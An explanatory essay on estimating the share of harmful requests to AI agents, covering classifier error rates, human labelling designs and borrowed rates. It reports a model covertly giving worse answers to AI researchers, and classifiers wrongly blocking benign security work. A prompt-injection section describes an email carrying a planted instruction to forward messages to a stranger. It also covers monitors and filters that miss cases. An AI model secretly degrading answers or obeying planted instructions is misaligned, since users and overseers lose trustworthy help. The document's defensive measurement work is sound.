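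Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, warns that the classifiers on generally available models may block malware analysis and exploit validation. Affected security professionals can apply for access with fewer blocks. Test designers can use these examples as realistic benign requests, but complaints about blocks can't show how common wrongful blocks are, because people who never encounter one have nothing to report.

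Users also couldn't complain about interventions they couldn't see. At first, Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to people who asked for help training frontier AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic then began openly sending these requests to the older model. The launch figure may exclude the earlier cases, because a silently weakened answer isn't a fallback.

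### Why a trigger rate isn't a misuse rate

Anthropic made its safety margin, the set of probably benign requests that it blocks out of caution, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After restoring the model in July, Anthropic explained what the classifiers should do with different kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, evading security software | Block all |
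| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |
| Out of scope | Scams without malware, stealing from crypto wallets, web scraping | Leave to other classifiers or allow |

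A trigger is therefore weak evidence of misuse. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and Anthropic notes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. The boundaries are also unsettled, since the table lists reverse engineering of malware as benign but, according to the October help page, the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Some triggers also come from evaluators and red teams.

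Long agent sessions raise the trigger rate further. If a classifier checks every action and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it will interrupt about 4% of harmless 40-action sessions and 33% of harmless 400-action sessions, assuming its errors are independent. A trigger rate just under 5% could therefore occur without any misuse. The rate could also rise because agents work for longer, even if the users and the classifier stay the same.

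Yet misuse could still be 5% or higher, because the safeguards don't cover every kind. If they triggered in 400 of 10,000 sessions and another 500 sessions involved scams outside their scope, the trigger rate would be 4% but misuse would be at least 5%. That many scams would be surprising in a coding tool, but the trigger rate can't rule them out.

The classifiers also miss some requests they are meant to catch. They seem to do well against simple attempts. One of Anthropic's external partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the testers added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Persistent attackers may do better, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward a general bypass in a brief round of testing before launch. If the safeguards catch at least half of the sessions with malicious cyber or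 biology requests, a 5% trigger rate means such sessions make up at most 10% of the total, which is too high an upper limit to help much in weighting a test suite.

The trigger rate is more useful for estimating how often the safeguards will block people. To estimate this, the designer needs the rate for similar work, in the same unit the suite uses, and with the current version of the safeguards.

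### Instructions planted in web pages and files

An agent can also encounter harmful instructions during a benign task. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the morning's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward all the others to a stranger. A count of harmful user requests would leave out this attack because the user's request was benign.

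Planted instructions need a separate estimate because they depend on what the agent reads more than on who uses it. The calculation has two steps:

share of tasks hijacked = share of tasks that meet a planted instruction × share of those in which the agent obeys

As a hypothetical example, if one page in 10,000 contained such an instruction and an agent read 30 pages per task, it would encounter one in about 0.3% of tasks. If it obeyed 1% of the time, it would be hijacked in about three tasks per 100,000.

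Testers can plant instructions in what an agent reads and measure how often it obeys them. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Such benchmarks don't measure how often agents encounter attacks in real use. The tool-call study doesn't report how many calls followed planted instructions, and the published trigger rates don't separate what users wrote from what agents read.

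Sampling random web pages wouldn't show how often agents encounter attackers' instructions, because attackers have every reason to put them where agents will find them. Exposure will also vary greatly between agents. One that works only on a company's internal files may encounter almost none, while one that reads emails from strangers can receive them from anyone who has the address. Exposure can also change overnight, since a single altered page on a popular site could reach thousands of users before anyone removes it.

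The best source of data on how often an agent encounters planted instructions is probably the record of what it has read. A company could scan a random sample of those pages and files for instructions addressed to an AI system and count the tasks that contained one. The scanner would miss well-hidden instructions and flag some harmless text, such as an article about prompt injection. Without such a count, a designer can test planted instructions as a separate stratum and report how often the agent follows them, but shouldn't include the result in a forecast for all traffic.

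Safeguards against malicious users may not stop these attacks. For example, the cyber classifiers aren't designed to catch an instruction to change the account number on an invoice, because this is fraud without malware.

### Browser agents

Agents that control a browser or a whole computer read whatever is on the screen and may act through accounts the user is logged in to. That exposes them to both malicious users and planted instructions. The tool-call study breaks down calls by field, such as finance or customer service, but doesn't give separate figures for agents that control a browser. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on malicious computer-use requests, and the model refused them about as often as Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had, but this doesn't show what share of real requests are harmful.

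The cyber trigger rate is an especially poor substitute here because the cyber classifiers don't cover solving captchas, evading anti-bot systems or automating purchases, which are all jobs for a browser agent. These requests are also hard to label as harmful or benign. For example, a request for a program that buys concert tickets may come from one fan or from a reseller who wants every seat.

### Agents on open-weight models

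Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on their own hardware. The company that trained the model then sees none of the requests, so it can't sample them, ban the sender or publish how often they trigger a safeguard. The agent may not have any safeguards, because whoever runs the model decides whether to add them.

Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting service, which does handle the traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of the tokens by late 2025. This figure covers text on one platform, so it doesn't show what share of agents use open-weight models or how widely the models are used worldwide. It also excludes models that people run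 privately.

The researchers worked from metadata, such as the time of a request and the number of tokens, and couldn't see any prompts or replies. They learned about topics from a classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. It sorted prompts by subject, such as programming, roleplay and translation, not as harmful or benign. Even with a category for misuse, this method would be a poor way to detect harmful requests to agents. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, but a planted instruction might sit far down a long document, and someone planning an attack could avoid the classifier by declining the discount.

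The harmful share may well be higher for open-weight agents than for Claude, because people Anthropic has blocked or banned can move to them. When Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report, it found that several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Blocking a harmful request may therefore only move it to another model. But many developers choose open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customize, and most of their requests are probably ordinary work.

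Claude's figures can't show which effect is larger. A company that deploys an open-weight agent can record and label its own traffic, which would be enough to weight its own tests. But people who run a model privately to avoid being watched won't appear in any such record, so a single estimate of the harmful share for all open-weight agents would be a guess.

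## Turning classifier flags into a prevalence estimate

People who run an agent can put all of its traffic through a classifier, but the share that the classifier flags isn't the harmful share. When harm is rare, the flagged share can easily be ten times too high. Correcting it takes some human labelling and some arithmetic, in seven steps:

1. Define the category and the unit of count.
2. Draw a random sample of all traffic.
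3. Run the classifier on the sample.
4. Have people label some of the items.
5. Use their labels to correct the flag rate.
6. Remove tester traffic.
7. State the result as an interval.

### Defining the category and drawing the sample

Suppose a company wants to know what share of conversations with its coding agent contain a request for help with malware. The people labelling the conversations will soon disagree about cases such as a user who asks what a suspicious file on their laptop does, or one who wants a working exploit to show a client that its server is vulnerable. The company should write down how to label such cases before anyone sees a result, and give dual-use requests their own label. If it changes the definition halfway through, it has to relabel the conversations it has already labelled.

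The sample has to come from all the traffic, and each conversation needs a known chance of selection, though the chances can differ. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors Claude's work for its own staff, which it samples at very uneven rates. According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, one monitor covered 25% of potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involved tools. An incident in the first sample stands for four, and one in the second for 500. The monitor also covered 0.02% of all traffic, but not consistently. Incidents found there can't be weighted because their chance of selection is unknown.

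Conversations that the company doesn't keep can't be sampled. If some customers pay for zero data retention, the estimate doesn't apply to them.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose an agent receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign requests. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, so the precision is 8.3%. Precision is this low, despite the classifier's low error rates, because benign requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

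With the same classifier, precision depends heavily on how common harmful requests are:

| Harmful share | Correct flags per 100,000 requests | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 1,890 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% |

When the harmful share falls tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the number of flags falls by only 7%. Someone watching the flag count would probably mistake that drop for noise.

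Real classifiers have similar error rates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude gets a short extra instruction after each reply to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. On Claude Fable 5, the technique flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful and these rates held, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and 999 false alarms.

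That is good enough for finding misuse. A reviewer would read about 14 flagged conversations for each harmful one, or fewer if they started with those to which Claude gave a high priority score. Since June, the technique has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. But using its flag rate as an estimate of the harmful share would overstate that share by a factor of about 11.

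### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that needs only the flag rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Flags come from harmful items that the classifier catches and benign ones that it gets wrong, so:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

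Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the flag rate is 1.089%. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 1% leaves 0.089%, and dividing that by 89% gives 0.1%, the true share.

The company needs to know the false-positive rate almost exactly. If it believes the rate is 1.1%, the top of the fraction becomes 1.089% − 1.1%, and the estimate is −0.012%, which is impossible. If it believes the rate is 0.9%, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true share. Each error is only a tenth of a percentage point, but that is as large as the share the company wants to measure. Where 10% of requests are harmful, the same mistake (1.1% instead of 1%) gives an estimate of 9.9%, which is close to the true share.

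Sensitivity is more forgiving. If the company believes it is 80% when it is really 90%, the estimate rises only from 0.1% to 0.113%.

To measure a 1% false-positive rate precisely enough, to within 0.02 percentage points, the company would have to run its classifier on about 950,000 requests that it already knows are benign. It can't assume that ordinary traffic is benign, because the harmful share of that traffic is what it is trying to estimate. It also can't rely on a rate measured on someone else's test set. Anthropic's Clio study found that safety classifiers wrongly flagged harmless programming questions related to security, so a false-positive rate from general chat is probably too low for a coding agent.

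Even if both rates were known exactly, the number of flagged requests would vary by chance from sample to sample. With 100,000 requests, this variation alone gives a 95% interval for prevalence of about 0.03% to 0.17%. A million requests would narrow the interval to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

A negative estimate means that the harmful share is indistinguishable from zero in the data. If a company replaces negative estimates with zero in many categories and then adds up the results, the total will be too high, because this removes errors that make the total too low and keeps those that make it too high. The company should add up the raw estimates and report an interval for each.

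The correction also has to use the error rates of the classifier that produced the flags. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported an 85% cut in Fable 5's biology blocks in August. A fall like that can happen without any change in what users ask. Suppose the harmful share stays at 0.1% while a new version of the classifier has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 0.09%. The flag rate drops from 1.089% to 0.165%, a fall of 85%. The correction still gives 0.1% with the new error rates, but it gives −0.94% with the old ones.

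### Labelling flagged and unflagged conversations

A company doesn't need to know its classifier's false-positive rate if people label a random sample of the flagged items and another of the unflagged ones. Statisticians call this a two-phase design, in which the classifier first sorts every item and people then label the samples. Sharma and colleagues used similar phases in their disempowerment study.

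Suppose the classifier flags 10,890 of 1,000,000 conversations. People label 1,000 of the flagged ones and find 83 harmful. If 8.3% of all the flagged conversations are harmful, the classifier has flagged about 904 harmful conversations, or 0.09% of the million.

That leaves 989,110 unflagged conversations. People label 5,000 of these and find none harmful, but some of the rest could still be. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in 5,000 is (1 − *p*)^5,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.06%. In general, when people find no cases among *n* items, the upper end of a 95% range is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

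Here, 3 ÷ 5,000 is 0.06%, and 0.06% of 989,110 conversations is about 593. The total is therefore between 904 and about 1,497, or 0.09% to 0.15% of all conversations.

This range doesn't include sampling error in the flagged group. Finding 83 harmful conversations in 1,000 is compatible with a true share of about 6.6% to 10.0%, or 720 to 1,090 of the flagged conversations. Including this error makes the range about 0.07% to 0.17%, which is a little wider than necessary because both samples are unlikely to be at their extremes at once.

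If the true share is 0.1% and the classifier's sensitivity is 90%, there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the classifier has missed 100. The labellers then had a 60% chance of finding none of those 100, so it is unsurprising that they found none. If they had found one, it would have stood for 198 conversations and raised the estimate by a fifth. Estimates from this design can therefore vary from month to month only because a labeller happened to find one missed conversation or didn't.

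The design is still much better than labelling at random. People who labelled 6,000 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find about six harmful ones, a count compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.04% to 0.22%.

The labels also show how well the classifier works on this traffic. In the example, its false-positive rate is about 1%. Its sensitivity is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 60% (if the classifier missed 593 harmful conversations) to 100% (if it missed none), even before accounting for sampling error among the flags. Companies that publish a single sensitivity figure for live traffic have either labelled a great many unflagged conversations or made an assumption about them.

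More labels in the unflagged group would narrow the range, but slowly. Reducing that group's contribution from 0.06 percentage points to 0.01 takes about 30,000 labels. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of reading, and a long agent session takes far longer to read. The company can reduce this work by using the classifier's scores. Conversations that the classifier almost flagged are more likely to be harmful than those it scored near zero, so the company can put them in a third group and label more of them. It still has to label some conversations from the lowest-scoring group, because a well-disguised request may score very low.

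The unflagged group matters more for rarer categories. In *sharetrawl*, the collection of published chats, a strong model checked 2,000 conversations that a cheap model had rejected, and it flagged one of them. That result is compatible with up to about 540 missed conversations in the whole collection. This is a small correction to the 14,998 flagged conversations, but it is more than the 326 tagged for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, so the check can't rule out that the cheap model missed most of the conversations in that category.

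Labelling unflagged conversations is impractical for the rarest harms. To show that fewer than one in a million contain a request for help with a biological weapon, people would have to read three million and find no such request.

### Letting a model do more of the labelling

The two-phase estimate is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. A model labels everything, people label a small part, and the differences between them on that part correct the model's total:

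estimate = average model label on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the items people checked

If harmful counts as 1 and benign as 0, a false alarm contributes −1 to the correction and a miss contributes +1. When people check a larger share of some groups than others, each contribution is multiplied by the number of items the checked item stands for. In the example, the model flagged 10,890 conversations and labellers checked 1,000 of them, so each checked flag stands for 10.89 conversations. They found 917 false alarms, so the correction removes 9,986 flags and leaves 904. Each miss in the unflagged group would have added 198, but they found none.

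The model's labels can also be probabilities, such as 0.3 for a conversation that looks somewhat suspicious. The formula stays the same, and the estimate uses more of the information the model provides.

The method is attractive because its estimate is right on average no matter how bad the model is, as long as people check a random selection and label it correctly. A bad model only makes the estimate less precise, but that loss of precision can be severe when harm is rare. The table shows the standard error, roughly how far off an estimate typically is, for four ways to use 6,000 human labels when the true share is 0.1%.

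| Use of the 6,000 human labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Label at random and ignore the classifier | 0.041 |
| Label at random and apply the formula | 0.129 |
| Label at random, but scale the classifier's labels down to suit its precision | 0.039 |
| Label 1,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations | 0.017 |

Applying the formula to a plain random sample gives an estimate three times worse than ignoring the classifier. The correction has to cancel about 10,000 false alarms, but it must estimate that number from the roughly 60 that appear in a random sample of 6,000 conversations. A later version of the method fixes this problem by giving the classifier less weight, but it barely improves on ignoring the classifier. Most of the gain comes from choosing which conversations people read.

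#### When the judge is also a model

Reading 6,000 conversations is slow and intrudes on users' privacy, so many companies will want to replace the human labellers with a stronger model. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the correction pulls the estimate toward the stronger model's labels, including any mistakes in them.

The 78% figure from Zhang and colleagues, for example, is a rate of agreement with a stronger classifier, not a sensitivity measured against human labels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.2% of benign ones. If the true share of harmful conversations is 0.1%, the stronger classifier flags 0.28% of all conversations. An analyst who corrects the weaker classifier against the stronger one will also get 0.28%, and a larger sample will make that wrong estimate look more certain without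 correcting it.

False alarms distort the estimate most in the unflagged group. If the model judge wrongly calls one in 1,000 benign conversations harmful, it will mislabel about five of the 5,000 sampled. Each stands for 198 conversations, so the estimate roughly doubles, from 0.09% to 0.19%. A person can check those five conversations in an afternoon and correct the errors.

Misses are harder to correct for. If the judge catches only half of the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, 5,000 labels count as only 2,500. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.12% instead of 0.06%, and the top of the range rises from 0.15% to 0.21%. The judge may well miss many of these conversations, since a disguise that got past the classifier can get past the judge too, especially if both are versions of the same model. With self-assessment, the model that had the conversation also grades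 it, so an argument that got it to help may also get it to grade the conversation as harmless.

Companies sometimes add another model to filter out false alarms before people see the flags. This is sensible when reviewers are short of time, but the filter also removes real cases. thezvi reports that in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, such filters cut false positives about 185-fold and in two cases discarded most of the true positives. If a filter keeps 40% of real cases and ten come through, the best estimate is that there were 25 before filtering. Someone has to test the filter on cases with known answers to find out what percentage it keeps.

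People also make mistakes, and if they wrongly mark just 1% of the false alarms as harmful, the 83 becomes 92 and the estimate rises by about a tenth. Having two people label some conversations independently shows how often they disagree, but it won't reveal errors that both of them make, such as believing a user who falsely claims to be a security researcher.

### Removing tester traffic

Some of the requests that labellers correctly mark as harmful come from people testing the system. In a rare category, testers can account for nearly all of these requests.

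Anthropic's August risk report contains an unusually clear example. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations to review.

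Anthropic therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn in the transcripts from the period, prompting it to look for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | 63% |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 32% |
| Everyone else | 62 | 5% |

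Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Counting every flag as an attempt at misuse would have given a total of 1,197, even though the reviewers found no clear case.

The flags amount to about nine per million exchanges, or 0.5 per million without the testers and Anthropic's own teams. Both rates are rough because they divide transcripts by exchanges, and a transcript can contain many exchanges. The 133 million exchanges also may not include the work of Anthropic's own teams, whose transcripts are in the 1,197. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, describes the review as covering retained transcripts, so any exchanges Anthropic hadn't kept would count in the 133 million but couldn't have been flagged.

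#### How far the zero can be trusted

Excluding red-team transcripts assumes that everyone on a red team was really testing. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, which were responsible for vetting the contractors. A red-teaming role would have been good cover, because questions about pathogens would have looked like assigned work. Staff read a random 30 of the 378 red-team transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning in those either. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with misuse in up to 10% of the 378, or about 38 transcripts.

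Staff read all 62 transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk, so there is no sampling error, but they didn't read the ones it missed. At self-assessment's 1% false-positive rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 1.3 million false alarms, so the threshold for "high risk" must have been far stricter. Classifiers usually miss more at a stricter threshold. Staff found no truly harmful transcripts among the 62. If Sonnet 5 caught half of all such transcripts, there were probably no more than four, but there could have been 28 if it caught only a tenth.

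Labelling unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much here, because even if 5,000 were clean, up to 0.06% of the rest could still contain harmful content. The red-team transcripts could be more useful. Anthropic can find out which contractors were told to ask for dangerous biology and check what share of their harmful requests Sonnet 5 flagged. That would provide an estimate of Sonnet 5's sensitivity, although real attackers may be more careful than people doing an exercise.

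#### What the scan doesn't show about customers

There is no reason to expect the contractors and customers to ask for help with weapons equally often. The contractors were doing paid work, mostly in short conversations, and probably expected someone to review it. Customers choose their own questions, and those who use agents may keep a session going for hours. The scan also looked only for biological content, so it can't be used to estimate how often people ask for help with cyberattacks or fraud.

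Even if contractors were a random sample of customers and Sonnet 5 missed nothing, finding no bad actors among 50,000 people would still be compatible with a rate of up to six per 100,000. In a service with 100 million users, that would be up to 6,000 people.

The episode also shows that a company can leave out traffic without knowing it. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. thezvi argues that there is a good chance that someone who gets past the classifiers did so through a gap like this one, without a jailbreak. A random sample of the traffic the classifiers cover would contain no conversations that came through such a gap.

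#### Finding the testers in ordinary traffic

No company has a complete list of the people testing its public product. It knows its own staff and the red teams it hires, and it can search for prompts copied from published benchmarks, but independent researchers and curious users are harder to recognize. The company only needs to look for testers among the conversations that labellers marked harmful, because testers are too small a part of the total for removing them to change the denominator much. In the malware example, that means checking 83 conversations instead of a million.

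Suppose 33 of the 83 came from known testers. The remaining 50 are 5% of the labelled flags, which gives about 545 conversations, or 0.05% of the million. If the company can't tell whether ten of those 50 also came from testers, it should calculate the share both with them (0.05%) and without them (0.04%).

### Stating the interval

With the 33 known testers removed, the flagged group gives a range of 0.04% to 0.07% after allowing for sampling error. The unflagged group could add as much as 0.06 percentage points. The company could report that between 0.04% and 0.13% of conversations with its coding agent in June contained a request for help with malware, excluding known testers.

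This interval covers only sampling error, not disagreement about what counts as harmful, which can matter just as much. If the labellers also marked 40 of the 1,000 flagged conversations as dual-use, counting those as harmful would add 0.04 percentage points to the estimate. The company should publish that figure separately so that readers with a stricter policy can add it.

The interval is also a weak guide to July, because a few heavy users may send a large part of the harmful requests. If one account is behind 40% of the harmful conversations and the company bans it, the share falls by 40%, even if everyone else behaves as before. Estimating the share for each of several weeks would show how much it varies. Counting the accounts behind the harmful conversations would also help, because 50 conversations from 50 people are better evidence about next month than 50 from one person.

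## Combining incomplete sources into a range for one agent

An outside evaluator, or a company that hasn't launched its agent, has no traffic to sample and label. Either can estimate the harmful share by splitting the expected traffic into groups, borrowing a rate for each group from the most similar product that somebody has measured, and averaging the rates, weighted by each group's share of traffic. The estimate will be a wide range, but that can be enough to choose between two designs.

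### Borrowing a rate for each group

The groups should separate traffic that is likely to differ in its harmful share. This usually means splitting traffic by product surface, such as a coding tool, a browser or an API, and then by kind of user, such as vetted businesses and anonymous free accounts. The groups must not overlap, and together they must cover all traffic, because a group the evaluator forgets counts as zero. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the same problem in AI risk models generally. A model that covers only some of the ways things can go wrong gives a lower bound on the risk.

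Each group then needs a source, usually a chat rate, a safeguard's trigger rate or a pilot. Pilot results are easy to overgeneralize. If a company checks 2,000 tasks from invited testers and finds nothing harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15%, but that limit applies only to people like those testers.

The next step is to convert every rate to the unit that the test suite scores. Suppose the suite scores tasks, and 0.05% of tool calls serve harmful requests. The harmful share of tasks is about 0.1% if harmful tasks take half as many calls as ordinary ones, but only 0.0125% if they take four times as many. Traffic shares need the same unit, so if a business plan says that coding brings in 60% of revenue, that figure can't be used as coding's share of tasks.

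Finally, the evaluator widens each range for every way in which the source differs from the new product. How much to widen is a judgement, but past measurements give some idea of how far rates can move:

| Difference from the source | How much measured rates differed |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Nearly threefold, on the same two million published messages |
| Users | Twofold, between WildChat and ShareChat under the same classifier |
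| Subject | More than eightfold, between Claude conversations about relationships and about software |
| Model and date | About twofold for the median category of disallowed reply, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 |

All of these figures come from chat, and some describe bad replies instead of requests, so I would treat them as rough minimums for agents. Suppose another company finds that 0.06% of its coding tasks are harmful. An evaluator might allow a factor of 2 for different users and 1.5 for the age of the data, which multiply to a factor of 3 in each direction and give a range of 0.02% to 0.18%. When the direction of a difference is known, the evaluator should shift the range instead of widening it both ways. For instance, a rate from anonymous free accounts is probably too high for vetted businesses.

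### A worked example

The total is the sum of each group's contribution:

total = Σ (traffic share × group prevalence)

The inputs in this table are invented:

| Group | Share of tasks | Harmful share within the group | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 0.02–0.2% | 0.012–0.12 |
| Browsing | 30% | 0.05–0.5% | 0.015–0.15 |
| Open API | 10% | 0.1–2% | 0.01–0.2 |
| All tasks | 100% | | 0.037–0.47 |

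Between 0.037% and 0.47% of tasks are harmful, a 13-fold range. The API accounts for a tenth of tasks but 43% of the upper end, so it is the group to measure first. Cutting the API's upper limit to a quarter, from 2% to 0.5%, would lower the top of the total range from 0.47% to 0.32%. The same proportional cut would lower it to 0.36% for browsing and 0.38% for coding. Lowering the API's limit would also take little work, since a random sample of 600 API tasks would be enough if none were harmful.

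The range also depends on the API's share of traffic. If that share were 20%, with coding at 50%, the top of the range would be 0.65%.

Adding the three upper ends assumes all three groups' true rates are at the top of their ranges at once. If the errors were independent, and each range were a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, the interval for the total would shrink to roughly 0.07% to 0.34%. But Jackson and colleagues caution that risk models often assume independence without good reason. Here, one mistake could easily affect all three groups, for example if their rates came from the same classifier. The wider range is safer unless the sources are truly separate.

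The evaluator should repeat the calculation for each category of harm that the suite tests, since most of the fraud might come through the browser and most of the malware through the API.

### One company's rate applied to a whole industry

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used borrowed figures to estimate how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when US users seek support. No source gave that number, so they started with OpenAI's finding that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to an estimated 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024, rising to 243 million by December 2025. They then assumed, based on OpenAI's figures, that the share of bad replies fell from 60% to 8% over the two years.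 This gave about 2.4 million conversations with bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The total depends heavily on two figures taken from other sources. ChatGPT's share of US use fell from about 80% to 60% over the period, so a growing share of the estimate covers products that OpenAI never measured, including companion apps popular with teenagers. The bad-reply rates come from tests on challenging conversations. Bad replies are probably less common in ordinary conversations, so 4 million could be far too high.

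Mengesha and colleagues trust the trend more than the totals, because a bias that is the same in both years cancels out. But after allowing for errors of a factor of 1.5 to 2 in each input, they put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that use was growing while each conversation became safer.

They also give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The 13-fold range in the worked example is narrow enough, but the attempt to convert Anthropic's ban count into a number of harmful requests gave an 1,800-fold range, which is too wide. Estimates of intentional misuse often exceed the limit because attackers don't identify themselves and nobody reports the attacks that fail. When the team tried its method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, it couldn't classify either trend.

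### What moves the rate over time

A borrowed rate is always somewhat out of date, partly because AI gains new abilities. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and anyone could download software that provides much of the tooling. A rate measured in early 2025 would probably include very little of this activity.

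The number of ordinary users changes too. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. If the newcomers were all harmless and as active as existing users, the harmful share of requests would have halved without any attacker leaving.

Requests for attack code may jump on the day of a security update, because some of the criminals in Anthropic's September cases race to exploit newly patched flaws before everyone has installed the patch. The effect of prices is harder to predict. A cheaper agent makes bulk spam more profitable, but it also attracts ordinary customers, and attackers who use stolen API keys don't pay at all.

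#### Where blocked users go

After a ban or refusal, some people move to other products and others keep using the same one. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who were using Claude's output to train Alibaba's models. The operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool, so the ban may hardly have changed the number of requests.

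Other users combine products. In the cases Axios covered in *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out their schemes with other models. Legitimate users can also switch easily. Aubakirova and colleagues found that capable new open-weight models could gain a significant share of use on OpenRouter within weeks.

How many people move probably depends on how determined they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but raises concern about highly motivated ones. If a strict product loses its casual rule-breakers and keeps its most persistent attackers, its harmful share will fall, but the remaining harmful requests will be harder to catch.

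Social media offers better measurements of displacement. When Reddit closed over 2,000 communities, 15.6% of the affected users left the site, according to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became much more toxic. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two banned Reddit communities to their new websites. Both communities posted less there, though one showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization.

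These results may understate displacement between AI products. A forum that moves loses part of its audience, but someone who wants malware from an AI product doesn't need an audience. An evaluator whose product is more permissive than the source product should therefore raise the upper end of the range and revisit the estimate when a competitor tightens its rules.

#### A few very active customers

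One customer can account for most of the requests in a category. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. A studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps, and they sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That would be about 2.4% of the traffic on a service that handled 100 million messages in the same period.

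A source's harmful rate may therefore be high because of a single customer that the new product will never have. It is just as possible that the new product will have such a customer and the source did not, so a small product's harmful share may depend mostly on whether it gets one. If the source allows it, the evaluator should calculate the rate both with and without the largest offender.

### Misuse that no detector sees

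The dating apps also show that labelling conversations can miss harmful use. A careful human reader would have marked these conversations benign, because the apps' instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app and no single exchange revealed that users believed they were talking to people.

One way to represent this is to divide the estimate by the share of harmful tasks that a reader could recognize. Nobody knows that share. If it were between 30% and 90%, the range in the worked example would become 0.04% to 1.6%. I would report this as a second range next to the first and state the assumption, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own. Merging the two ranges would mix a guess about hidden misuse with measured rates.

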